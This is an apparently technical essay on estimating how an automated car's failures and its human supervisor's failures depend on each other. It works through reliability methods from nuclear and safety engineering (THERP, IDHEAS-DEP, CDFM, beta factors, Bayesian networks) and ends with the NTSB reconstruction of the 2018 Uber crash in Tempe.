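The handbook's closest case to a supervised vehicle is one person checking another's work. Swain and Guttmann thought zero dependence would be very unusual in that case and complete dependence unlikely, which seems a fair starting point for a supervisor. But a checker can take time to examine finished work, whereas the supervisor has to judge an action, or the absence of one, while the car is moving.

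One failure also leads to the next in a different way. Swain and Guttmann argue that in most human tasks, an error affects the next task through the person's reaction to having made it. For example, someone might become extremely anxious and then do the next task badly. But when the automation fails, the supervisor has made no error and may not know that anything has happened. Swain and Guttmann's list of common influences on several tasks still applies, and it includes what a person expects to see. A supervisor who expects the car to brake for a queue may be slow to notice that it isn't braking.

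The usual signs of a high or low dependence level need more adjustment. In a control room, two tasks may be minutes or hours apart, and at the same panel or in different buildings, so closeness in time and place helps an analyst tell strong dependence from weak. In a vehicle, the automation's failure and the supervisor's response are always seconds apart and in the same place, so both criteria, taken literally, would push every case towards a high level. Neither would distinguish a slow drift from a sudden swerve. Comparing the time the supervisor has left with the time needed to respond is a better guide. Location is still relevant where it means a shared environment, such as spray or darkness that affects both cameras and eyes.

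Shared cues are easier to apply to automated vehicles. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) includes the failure to recognise a common cue among the causes of joint human failures in nuclear plants. A supervisor who relies on the car's display of detected objects gets all their information from the car's sensors, which would justify a higher dependence level than for one who looks through the windscreen.

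An analyst cannot choose a low dependence level just because one of the two performers is a computer. Control-room analysts expect more dependence when the same person or crew performs both actions, and by that criterion an automated system and its human supervisor would have low dependence. The criterion is misleading here because the supervisor's attention depends on how the automation has behaved over the previous weeks.

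An analyst who applies these levels to driving therefore has to justify the choice of level using the details of the driving task. Koopman and Osyk's rate of unsuccessful mitigation avoids this difficulty, but a company then has to measure the rate.

The level also depends on the route. If k is the supervisor's average failure probability over all demands, the covariance formula for shared difficulty gives

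a = Cov(θA, θS) / (P(A) × (1 − k))

In the two-class example, a is 0.10 when 0.1% of demands are hard, 0.25 when 1% are, and 0.27 when 10% are. The dependence level would therefore lie between low and moderate on the quietest route, and between moderate and high on the other two.

### Two meanings of k

That calculation used the supervisor's average error probability as k, whereas Swain and Guttmann defined k as the error probability without dependence. This substitution can give impossible results. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, treat k as the overall probability of the later failure, B, and point out that P(B | A) then cannot exceed P(B)/P(A), because the joint probability of A and B cannot exceed P(B). In their example, P(A) is 0.7 and P(B) is 0.04, so P(B | A) can be at most 0.057, but THERP's formula for low dependence gives 0.088.

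This ceiling causes no problem in the running example, because the automation fails much less often than the supervisor would. But if an early prototype needs rescuing on one mile in ten, and the supervisor's average failure probability over all miles really is 0.01, then the conditional failure probability cannot be more than 0.1, and moderate dependence, at 0.15, is impossible. Swain and Guttmann's definition of k avoids the contradiction, because the supervisor's true average is then higher than k and must be at least 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. An analyst who takes k from people driving manually is closer to Swain and Guttmann's definition, and should not describe the figure as the supervisor's average.

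Herberger and Boring also prove that the formulas break the laws of probability if an analyst applies the same level in both directions, unless the two failures are equally likely. For example, the high-dependence formula gives a probability of about one half that the automation fails on a mile where the supervisor is unready. Multiplying this by the 0.01 probability that the supervisor is unready gives a 0.005 probability per mile that both happen, which is fifty times the probability that the automation fails at all. The formulas are safe only in the direction the crash model needs, from the automation's failure to the supervisor's.

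As a replacement for THERP's levels, Herberger and Boring put high dependence halfway between independence and the greatest dependence that the two probabilities allow. The next level is halfway between independence and high, and the lowest is halfway between independence and that level. In the running example this gives 0.505, 0.26 and 0.13, against THERP's 0.505, 0.15 and 0.06. They construct levels of negative dependence in the same way, so their scale would also cover the careful test driver. Their levels are always consistent with the laws of probability, but the halving is as much a convention as THERP's weights, and at the lowest level it predicts more than twice the crash rate that THERP does.

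### What stands behind the weights

Yang and Park object that THERP's weights have no documented technical basis. They add that the handbook recommended revising the values once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. In their draft, however, Swain and Guttmann promised a rationale for where they had placed the levels. They also acknowledged that much of their modelling rested on their own judgement, and hoped that others would verify it. The criticism is therefore safest when limited to the claim that the values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 were not set by measurement.

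To estimate a from experiments, Yang and Park turned the formula round. Let w be the number of trials in which the earlier action failed, and m the number in which both actions failed. Then m/w estimates the conditional failure probability, and

a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

They set any negative result to zero. For a supervisor who misses 30 of 100 automation failures, with k = 0.01, the formula gives 29/99, or 0.29.

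Yang and Park's data came from students operating a simplified simulator of a nuclear plant, because professional operators rarely made errors on it. In the scenario they analysed, the students raised the reactor's power from 2% to 50%. There were eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 trials for each pair and a different student in each trial. In each pair, only one or two students failed both actions. The estimates of a ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's value for moderate dependence.

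These counts are so small that they are consistent with almost any dependence level. One of the 100% estimates comes from a single student, the only one to fail the earlier step, who then failed the next one. The 20% estimate comes from five students who failed the earlier step, one of whom also failed the later one. An exact 95% confidence interval for one in five runs from about 0.5% to 72%, which covers low, moderate and high dependence. All eight pairs include at least one joint failure. A pair with none would have produced an estimate of zero, so the eight do not show what is typical.

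The choice of k may also have pushed the estimates up. Yang and Park assumed that earlier actions had influenced every action in the experiment, so they could not measure a basic error probability free of dependence. They instead used 0.001, a standard value for a simple action from another method, SPAR-H. But the students failed the earlier action in these pairs in 6% to 33% of trials, so 0.001 looks low for these students. If their basic error probability on the later step of the 20% pair was 0.2, the estimate of a for that pair falls to zero. Some students may also have been weaker than others at everything, which would make failures cluster even if no error led to another.

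Yang and Park looked for conditions that predict a. Dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the operator's screen, and 28 points higher when they involved different kinds of mental work. They suggest the second result arises because diagnosing a problem and acting on it are often parts of one continuous task. Their six factors together explained 37% of the variation. The fitted equation predicts 68% for the pair with the estimate of 20%. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and list the single scenario, the few action pairs, the assumed k and the crude same-or-different coding of the factors among its limitations.

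The estimation formula would work for a vehicle, with w as the number of automation failures and m as the number that the supervisor did not rescue. An analyst with those data could use m/w directly, as Swain and Guttmann advised, and would need the value of a only to predict what happens with a different k.

### Building the weight from named causes

SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, uses THERP's approach to dependence in a simpler procedure. In the NRC's step-by-step guide, an analyst classifies the task as diagnosis or action, rates the conditions that shape performance, calculates an error probability from them, adjusts it for dependence and finally deals with minimum values. A driver's fatigue could enter both the rating of conditions and the adjustment for dependence, so the analyst would have to decide where it belongs and count it only there.

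NRC staff have since developed a method that requires the analyst to identify the source of the dependence. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) ask whether two human actions share a function or system, occur close together in time, involve the same people, take place in the same location or follow the same procedure. For each relationship that applies, the analyst considers specific ways the first failure could make the second more likely, discards those that do not fit, and assigns the rest a low, medium or high value from a table. For example, a wrong idea of the situation can add as much as 0.35, and frequent interruption only 0.007.

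If the values are d1, d2 and so on, the quick version of the method combines them with the basic error probability as

P(S | A) = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − d1)(1 − d2)…

This is the probability that at least one of several independent causes makes the person fail. If D is the part that comes from dependence alone, 1 − (1 − d1)(1 − d2)…, the expression becomes D + (1 − D)k. This is THERP's formula with D in place of a, so a small k again hardly matters once D is large. An IDHEAS-DEP analyst builds the weight D from separate causes, which a critic can dispute one by one, instead of choosing it in a single overall judgement as a THERP analyst does.

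Kichline and colleagues did not design their values for driving, but an analyst can try them on a car that fails to brake for a queue. Suppose two seconds remain and the supervisor needs about one and a half. The table gives 0.1 when the time available is between one and two times the time required. The supervisor also has to infer the failure from the lack of braking, and a cue that must be inferred can add 0.2. Then D = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, the conditional failure probability is 0.29, and the running example has one crash per 35,000 miles. The supervisor probably also believes that the car has seen the queue. If the analyst adds 0.3 for this wrong mental model, the conditional failure probability rises to 0.50.

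But that last addition would break one of the method's rules. Kichline and colleagues warn analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure. The supervisor's trust in the car built up long before this queue, so it belongs in k, as do night driving and boredom. If an analyst estimates k from alert people with no experience of the automation, and then leaves trust out of D because it existed beforehand, the calculation omits trust entirely.

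Other parts of the method also assume that the first failure was human. In a later summary, *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022) explain that the mental cause of the first failure should also affect the second action. A software fault has no mental cause that could carry over to the supervisor. The time rule transfers better, since it sets the added value to 1 when the time available is less than the time required. But it uses a single estimate for each time, and drivers vary in how long they need. If a fifth of supervisors need more than the two seconds available, at least a fifth will fail, even though the typical supervisor has time to spare and the table gives only 0.1.

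The guidance is a research document and does not bind plant operators. In a November 2025 notice, *Research Information Letter Report*, the NRC asked for public comments on the guidance by 26 January 2026.

### Shared failure events

EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, completed a different approach in 2025. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, explain that older methods can produce tens of thousands of combinations of human failures, each of which needs an assessment. In CDFM, the analyst starts from causes, looking for a believable mechanism that would defeat a whole group of actions. The analyst writes a short narrative of how it would do so and adds the mechanism to the risk model as a separate event. Each action in the group then fails if either the shared event or its own failure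 occurs. Engineers treat common-cause hardware failures in much the same way, often with a beta factor, the fraction of one component's failures that they assume will also disable the other.

The analyst can set the shared event's probability in two ways. If the actions' probabilities of a thinking error are similar, roughly within a factor of ten, the analyst may take the lowest. Otherwise the analyst estimates the shared mechanism's probability separately. In a worked example, seven operator actions protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps, and their probabilities range from 0.00014 to 0.027. Thornsbury and colleagues judge most shared mechanisms negligible because the operators have so many alarms and procedures. The remaining mechanism is that the crew might concentrate on the wrong problem, for which they recommend 0.0005 when less than an hour is available. Taking the lowest of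 the seven probabilities would have given 0.00014. They leave the choice between the two values to a later check of whether the result is reasonable.

None of these numbers suits a driver, who has seconds instead of most of an hour and may have no alarm. The requirement for a narrative would be more useful. "The supervisor assumes that the car has detected the lorry" describes one mechanism that defeats both braking and steering, and an engineer can look for ways to prevent it, which is hard to do with a label such as "moderate dependence". However, an analyst assigns no probability to a mechanism they fail to think of. Reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws in CDFM, but they wanted better documentation of the technical basis for identifying the shared events.

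### Floors for joint human error

Partly to allow for such omissions, many nuclear analysts set a minimum on the joint probability of several human failures. Presley and colleagues trace the practice to NRC advice that the combined probability in one accident sequence should not normally go below about 0.00001. The reason was that analysts can hardly rule out rare events, such as a heart attack, that would prevent every action at once. Some later documents lowered the minimum to 0.000001. Presley and colleagues think the NRC may have meant the figure only as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence, but analysts have often read it as an absolute limit.

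A floor keeps potentially important sequences from dropping out of the results when many small probabilities are multiplied together. It also partly accounts for influences that the models omit, such as a poor safety culture. Presley and colleagues object that a floor can make a sequence with two chances of recovery look as dangerous as one with five, and that it doesn't show what a plant should improve. It can also count the same cause twice. If one heart attack explains the floor in two sequences, adding 0.00001 for each gives double its true contribution. CDFM keeps a floor but enters it as a single event linked to nearly all the operators' actions after an accident begins, which should let the software treat it as one cause.

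The floor does not apply to the running example's product of 0.000001, because that product is a rate per mile and combines a machine failure with one human failure. The floor becomes relevant with two people on board, as AVSC recommends for early testing. If each has a k of 0.01 and all the failures are independent, both people miss 1 automation failure in 10,000, and the vehicle crashes once in 100 million miles. This joint human error probability of 0.0001 is ten times the floor, so comparing it with the floor would not alert the analyst.

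If the driver's dependence on the automation is high and the second person's dependence on the driver is moderate, both miss the failure with probability 0.505 × 0.151, or 0.076, and the vehicle crashes once in 131,000 miles. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because Swain and Guttmann keep the analysis simple by letting each failure depend only on the one immediately before it. The calculation therefore leaves out the automation's direct effect on the second person, who has spent just as many uneventful hours in the same car.

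## Beta factors from common-cause failure analysis

When a flood or a bad batch of seals disables two pumps that do the same job, hardware engineers call it a common-cause failure. Their best-known model quantifies this dependence with a single number, the beta factor. An analyst can apply the same arithmetic to a supervised vehicle, but has to decide what the beta factor means when the backup is a person.

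### Splitting each channel's failures

The beta-factor model goes back to Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). Samanta and Mitra, who reviewed the early models for the NRC in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (1981), report that Fleming developed it at Gulf General Atomics for gas-cooled nuclear reactors.

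Let λ be one channel's failure rate, say per hour of operation. Fleming treats it as the sum of an independent rate, for failures that affect only that channel, and a common rate, for failures that disable both channels. The beta factor, β, is the common rate divided by λ. Each channel therefore fails alone at the rate (1 − β)λ, and both fail together at the rate βλ.

If these rates are constant, one channel survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). Both survive only if neither has had a failure of its own and no shared failure has occurred. Those three rates add up to 2(1 − β)λ + βλ, or (2 − β)λ. To get the probability that both have failed, start from 1, subtract each channel's survival probability, and add back the probability that both survive, because the two subtractions counted it twice:

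P(both have failed by time t) = 1 − 2e^(−λt) + e^(−(2 − β)λt)

For a car it is easier to work with a probability per mile. If each of two identical channels fails with a small probability p, the shared cause has probability βp, and each channel's own causes have a probability of about (1 − β)p. Both channels fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails from its own causes, so

P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

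The first term is proportional to p and the second to p squared, so nearly all joint failures in reliable equipment come from the shared cause. With β = 0.1, the shared-cause term is larger whenever p is below about 0.12.

| Each channel fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if β = 0.1 | Benefit of the second channel if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 5.5 times fewer failures |
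| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 | 9.3 times fewer |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 9.9 times fewer |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00001 | 10 times fewer |

A second channel can reduce the probability of failure by at most a factor of 1/β, however reliable the channels are. Adding more channels hardly helps if the shared cause disables them all. With p = 0.01, a third identical channel lowers the probability of total failure from 0.00108 to 0.00100, a reduction of 7%. If the channels were independent, it would lower that probability by a factor of 100.

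Littlewood cites a similar calculation for a system that needs two of its three channels to work. If the system may fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, independent channels could each fail with probability up to 0.018. With realistic common-cause failures, each channel's failure probability must be below 0.005.

### How IEC 61508 scores beta

Engineers with enough operating records can estimate β by counting failures. Fleming and Raabe did so for six types of component, and Samanta and Mitra report that the values clustered between 0.1 and 0.2. Littlewood gives a wider range, 0.07 to 0.4, for values that appeared to have some data behind them.

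A new system has no records. For that case IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, offers a scored checklist in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2000). (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission.) The engineer answers questions about defences against shared causes and adds up the points. These are some of the questions for logic units, the part of a safety system that decides what to do:

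| Defence | Question | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Are the channels on separate circuit boards? | 4 |
| Diversity | Does one channel use electronics and the other relays? | 7 |
| Competence | Have the designers had training on common-cause failures? | 5 |
| Control of the environment | Will heat, dust, vibration and so on stay within the tested range? | 4 |
| Environmental testing | Has someone tested the system against all relevant influences, to recognised standards? | 20 |

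For logic units, β is 5% for a total below 45 and falls in steps to 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the last for a total of 120 or more. For sensors and "final elements", such as valves, β falls from 10% to 1% over the same totals. IEC adds that values below these minimums would be difficult to justify.

IEC works through some examples, giving half marks for every defence except diversity. Two identical electronic channels score 44.5, so β is 5%. If one channel uses relays instead, and different people design, test and maintain the two, the total rises to 59 and β falls to 2%.

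Automatic self-tests can reduce β further, because shared causes often don't make every channel fail at once. When a cooling fan stops, one channel may overheat tens of minutes before the other, which leaves time to detect the first failure and shut the plant down. If tests run at least once a minute and catch 99% of faults, some of the points count three times. The two systems in the example then get β values of 1% and 0.5% for the failures that the tests can detect. But IEC allows this credit only if the equipment reaches a safe state before the shared cause affects all the channels, and a supervisor usually has only seconds to respond.

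IEC (2010) has since issued a second edition of IEC 61508. In *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) count 37 questions in it, covering eight kinds of defence, so the checklist approach remains in use.

### What beta multiplies when the channels differ

If two pumps are identical, multiplying either one's failure probability by β gives the same result. In the running example, the automation fails with probability 0.0001 and the supervisor with probability 0.01, so the choice changes the result by a factor of 100. In the preprint *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, Nero (2025) notes that traditional methods assume equal channels and proposes a separate β for each.

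Let q be the probability per mile of a shared cause that defeats both channels. Each channel's own causes then account for the rest of its failures, and

P(A and S) ≈ q + (P(A) − q) × (k − q)

where k here stands for the supervisor's total failure probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and the analyst multiplies it by the smaller of the two probabilities. Then q is 0.00001, and the joint probability is 0.00001 + 0.00009 × 0.00999, or about 0.0000109. Dividing by P(A) gives a conditional failure probability of 0.109. The supervisor rescues about 89 of every 100 automation failures, and the vehicle crashes once in 92,000 miles.

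As a compromise, an analyst might multiply β by the geometric mean of the two probabilities, √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001. With a β of 0.1, q is then 0.0001, which is the automation's entire failure probability. Every automation failure now comes from the shared cause, so the conditional failure probability is 1 and the supervisor never prevents a crash. Whether a β of 0.1 implies a useful supervisor therefore depends on which probability it multiplies.

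A larger β would make the second calculation impossible. The shared cause makes both channels fail, so it cannot occur more often than either of them fails. If the automation is the more reliable channel, q must be no greater than P(A). With the geometric mean, that requires

β × √(P(A) × k) ≤ P(A), and so β ≤ √(P(A) / k)

In the example, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1. Fleming and Raabe's upper value of 0.2 would mean that the shared cause defeats the automation twice as often as the automation fails, which is impossible.

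| β multiplies | Shared cause, if β = 0.1 | Conditional failure probability | Largest possible β |
|---|---|---|---|
| the smaller probability, 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.109 | 1 |
| the geometric mean, 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.1 |
| the ordinary average, 0.00505 | 0.000505 | impossible | 0.02 |
| the larger probability, 0.01 | 0.001 | impossible | 0.01 |

An analyst who gives each channel its own β must still choose which one to set, because the shared cause has a single probability and the second β follows from the first. If the supervisor is 100 times as likely to fail as the automation, a shared cause that accounts for 10% of the automation's failures must account for 0.1% of the supervisor's. Two values picked separately will usually be inconsistent.

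The analyst should multiply β by P(A) even when the supervisor's failure probability is smaller, because a crash model needs the share of automation failures that have a shared cause. Multiplying by the supervisor's probability would instead treat β as the share of supervisor failures that have a shared cause. For the early prototype that needs rescuing on one mile in ten, with a supervisor whose total failure probability is 0.01, that would give a q of 0.001 and a conditional failure probability of 0.019. Using P(A) for this prototype also means using k in Swain and Guttmann's sense, as the supervisor's failure probability without dependence, since the shared cause alone would account for the total of 0.01.

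Analysts can easily confuse this calculation with another that also uses a geometric mean. Samanta and Mitra describe how the Reactor Safety Study, which assessed accident risks at US nuclear plants, took the geometric mean of the highest and lowest plausible values of the *joint* probability. In the running example, the highest value is 0.0001 (complete dependence) and the lowest is 0.000001 (independence). Their geometric mean is 0.00001, so the conditional failure probability is 0.1 instead of 1.

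That is close to the 0.109 from the beta factor, but only by coincidence. The Reactor Safety Study's method sets the conditional failure probability to √k whenever the automation is the more reliable channel. If k fell to 0.0001, the result would fall to 0.01, even if the shared causes had not changed. Samanta and Mitra object more generally that a very low value for independent failures lowers the estimate, even when nobody has much confidence in that value.

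### Beta and the degree of dependence

Once β multiplies the automation's failure probability, it is almost the same quantity as THERP's degree of dependence, a. In a share β of automation failures, the shared cause defeats the supervisor too. In the remaining share, 1 − β, the supervisor fails only from his or her own causes. If k is the probability of those, then

P(S | A) = β + (1 − β)k

which is THERP's formula with β in place of a. If k is instead the supervisor's total failure probability, it already includes the shared cause, so the analyst has to subtract that part first. In the example this changes the equivalent a from 0.1 to 0.09999, which makes no practical difference.

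The match makes it easy to see what a borrowed hardware value would claim about a person:

| β | Where the value comes from | P(S \| A), with k = 0.01 | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | IEC, lowest for logic units | 0.015 | 669,000 |
| 0.01 | IEC, lowest for sensors and valves | 0.020 | 503,000 |
| 0.05 | IEC, highest for logic units | 0.060 | 168,000 |
| 0.1 | IEC, highest for sensors and valves | 0.109 | 92,000 |
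| 0.2 | Fleming and Raabe, highest | 0.208 | 48,000 |
| 0.4 | Littlewood, highest reported | 0.406 | 25,000 |

IEC's highest value for logic units equals THERP's *low* dependence. Its highest value for sensors and valves is below THERP's *moderate* dependence, which is 1/7. An analyst who used any IEC value would be claiming that the supervisor recovers from at least 89 of every 100 automation failures.

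### Why hardware values should not be borrowed

IEC limits the method to hardware. It warns in capital letters against assuming that the result includes software failures, and says that modelling those would not be practicable. But the most important automation failures in a vehicle are largely software and perception failures. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method before applying it to software in digital control systems, and stresses that the analysis has to identify attributes specific to software. The method probably needs adapting for a human supervisor too, since a human differs from hardware such as a relay at least as much as software does.

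The checklist would also give credit for the wrong things. Read literally, its questions on separation and diversity would give a supervisor nearly full marks, because a person shares no circuit board or maintenance with the computer and works on different physical principles. None of the questions covers whether the supervisor trusts the car, has noticed the stopped traffic or has two seconds left to brake. The questions on competence are about the people who design and maintain the equipment rather than the supervisor.

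Govardhan Rao and colleagues noticed part of this gap and collected 33 further questions, many about human factors and programmable controllers. One is whether the operator has more than ten years' experience with the system. Such experience is a sensible defence in a factory, but it may make a supervisor complacent, so the same answer could point to a higher β.

The model covers only some human errors, which also causes confusion. Samanta and Mitra quote the model's developers as claiming that it treats operator and maintenance errors accurately, because an error that damages one piece of equipment would probably damage an identical piece in the same way. This claim applies to people who cause equipment failures, such as a technician who leaves the valves of several pumps closed after a monthly test, but not to a person who is one of the two channels.

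Samanta and Mitra doubt the claim even for technicians. They separate common-cause failures, where an outside event disables several components, from cascades, where one component's failure leads to another's. A technician works in sequence, so a mistake on the first valve can carry over to the second and third, but a mistake on the third cannot affect the first. They argue that such errors need a separate model. Automation's influence on a supervisor also runs in one direction, since the supervisor's inattention does not make the software misread a lorry, but beta represents only an event that strikes both channels.

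Other critics questioned the ratio itself. Fleming and Raabe suggested that β might be a more fundamental measure than the common-cause failure rate because it varied so little between types of component. George Apostolakis rejected this and argued that the model, which requires failure rates over time, cannot describe a failure to act on demand. Supervisor failures are failures to act on demand. The version that uses probabilities per mile avoids this problem but loses the link to the records from which engineers estimated β. Edwards and Watson objected that nobody had shown dependent and independent failures to be similar enough in nature to justify dividing one by the other.

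Even for hardware, IEC calls the justification for a direct link between random failures and common-cause failures "tenuous", though it says the two have been correlated in practice. Maintenance is one likely reason, because equipment that fails more often is repaired more often, and each repair could introduce the same mistake in both channels. No such mechanism connects a car's failures with its supervisor's, and a car that fails more often may even keep the supervisor more alert.

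### The case for a single number

The strongest argument for using β anyway is that it prevents absurdly optimistic predictions. Suppose a company reports a k of 0.0001 from drills in which its test drivers expected a fault. The product rule then predicts one crash per 100 million miles. With β = 0.1, the prediction is one per 100,000 miles. Once a shared cause occurs, the model's prediction is also pessimistic, because it treats the supervisor as certain to fail.

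The beta-factor method is also easy to audit. A safety case might assume that at least 1 automation failure in 10 also defeats the supervisor, and a regulator can see that single assumption and reject it. The IEC checklist goes further and calls for documentary evidence of some defences, such as design reviews. IEC claimed only that such models were the best way forward at the time, not that the method was accurate.

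These are good reasons to prefer β to the product rule, but they don't support any particular value of β. If supervisors actually miss 30 failures in 100, an analyst who assumes β = 0.1 would still underestimate crashes by a factor of almost three. An auditor can check that the points in the checklist add up, but not whether relays should get seven of them, because IEC set the points by engineering judgement and knew of no data for calibrating them.

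It is also not obvious which failures an engineer should count. In the two-class example with easy and hard demands, about 83% of automation failures happen on hard demands, and the supervisor misses 30% of those. An engineer who labels every failure in hard conditions as common-cause will set β to 0.83, while one who counts only the failures that the supervisor also missed will get about 0.25. Only the second figure belongs in the formula. But hard conditions in this example make the supervisor more likely to fail, never certain to, so β restates the measured miss rate rather than describing a mechanism.

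Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as channels become more reliable. Engineers may remove independent faults more easily than shared ones, which would increase the shared fraction. He found little hard evidence either way, so an analyst who keeps the same β after a software update needs to justify that assumption.

β also combines spray on the road, misplaced trust and late warnings into one fraction, so it does not show whether a better camera, a shorter shift or an earlier alert would prevent more crashes. To compare those measures, an analyst has to replace β with separate estimates of how often each cause makes both the automation and the supervisor fail.

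## Writing shared causes into the model: the 2018 Tempe crash

An analyst can enter each shared cause, such as spray, a late warning or a distracting phone, into the risk model as a separate event with its own probability. A dependence level or beta factor then covers only the causes the analyst has not named. The fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a useful example because investigators established what both the automation and the supervisor did in the last six seconds before impact.

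### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards, through AND and OR gates, to the events that could cause it. For a supervised vehicle the top gate is an AND, since a crash requires both channels to fail. Suppose a shared cause C defeats both, and let A′ and S′ be the failures that the automation and the supervisor have from their own causes. C then appears in both branches, and the logic simplifies to

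(C or A′) and (C or S′) = C or (A′ and S′)

So C can cause a crash without any other failure. If its probability is 0.00001 per mile, it causes one crash per 100,000 miles. If an analyst enters it under two names, such as "spray blinds the cameras" and "spray blinds the supervisor", the software multiplies 0.00001 by itself, and C's predicted contribution falls to one crash per 10 billion miles.

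This simple tree assumes that C always defeats both channels, whereas most driving conditions only make failure more likely. A Bayesian network can represent that. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Let Z be a condition such as the weather, with an arrow to each channel, and add an arrow from the automation's failure to the supervisor's. Then

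P(A and S) = Σ P(z) × P(A | z) × P(S | A, z)

where the sum runs over the possible states z of the condition. Dividing by P(A) gives

P(S | A) = Σ P(z | A) × P(S | A, z)

When 1% of miles in the running example are hard, learning that the automation has failed raises the probability of a hard mile from 0.01 to 0.9. The conditional failure probability is about 0.30, the same as the covariance formula gives, but the network also shows which condition is responsible.

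Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, propose replacing the dependence levels used in human reliability analysis with Bayesian belief networks. They distinguish *static* causal dependence, where one failure is evidence about a condition that affects both tasks, from *dynamic* causal dependence, where the first failure changes the conditions for the second task, for example by using up time. Spray on the road would create static dependence, and a late warning would create dynamic dependence. Trust fits neither type well because it comes from the automation's earlier successes, so its arrow in the network should come from the automation's past record rather than from the current failure.

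Cheng and colleagues work through an example in which a nuclear crew must follow a procedure and then open a valve. They assume that the crew communicated successfully, which lowers the probability of poor teamwork from 0.438 to 0.430 in their calculation. (The correct figure is 0.436, because Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability of success, 0.987, and they divide by 1.) A crash model has to assume a failure instead. Using the same table, a communication failure would raise the probability of poor teamwork to 0.60 and that of harmful stress from 0.333 to 0.79. When failures are rare, observing one can reveal much more about the conditions than observing a success.

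### How a cause gets counted twice

In the running example, hard miles already account for a conditional failure probability of 0.30. If an analyst also keeps a beta factor of 0.29, which would have produced the same 0.30 without naming a cause, the model counts the effect of hard miles twice. The conditional failure probability rises to 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.30 = 0.50, and the predicted crash rate rises from one per 33,000 miles to one per 20,000.

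The beta factor should cover only what the named causes leave unexplained. If N is the conditional failure probability that the named causes produce, and r is the residual factor, then

P(S | A) = r + (1 − r) × N

If supervisors miss 40 of 100 recorded automation failures and N is 0.30, then r is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14. If they miss 30, r is zero. Without records, the analyst has to choose r by judgement, as with an ordinary beta factor, but less of the estimate depends on that judgement.

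k may also already include the effect of a shared cause. If k comes from test drives that included night shifts, it reflects some of the effect of darkness, and adding a separate night-time event would count that effect twice. The analyst should split k into one value for day and one for night, and check that their weighted average equals the original k.

Another mistake is to model a cause and its consequence as independent. Suppose an analyst assigns a failure probability of 0.1 to each of lax oversight, phone use and inattention. Treating them as independent causes gives a total of 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. But if lax oversight matters only because it permits phone use, and phone use matters only because it takes the supervisor's eyes off the road, the three form a single chain and the correct total is 0.1.

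### What happened in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a prototype automated car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any marked crossing. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the car from a Volvo XC90. The automation was driving, and an Uber employee, titled "vehicle operator", supervised it from behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

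| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (a laser sensor) detects an unknown object; the software treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
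| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle; the software soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Hold continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; the car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
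| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors tracked the pedestrian until the crash, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no past movement to extrapolate from. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crosswalks.

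By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could have avoided the pedestrian only by braking harder than Uber allowed. In such an emergency, Uber's software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the speed of impact.

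The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's automation was on because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. With no response from the driver, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

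The operator had completed the route 73 times with the automation on. On the crash trip, she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. Records showed her account streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, while this operator had about one.

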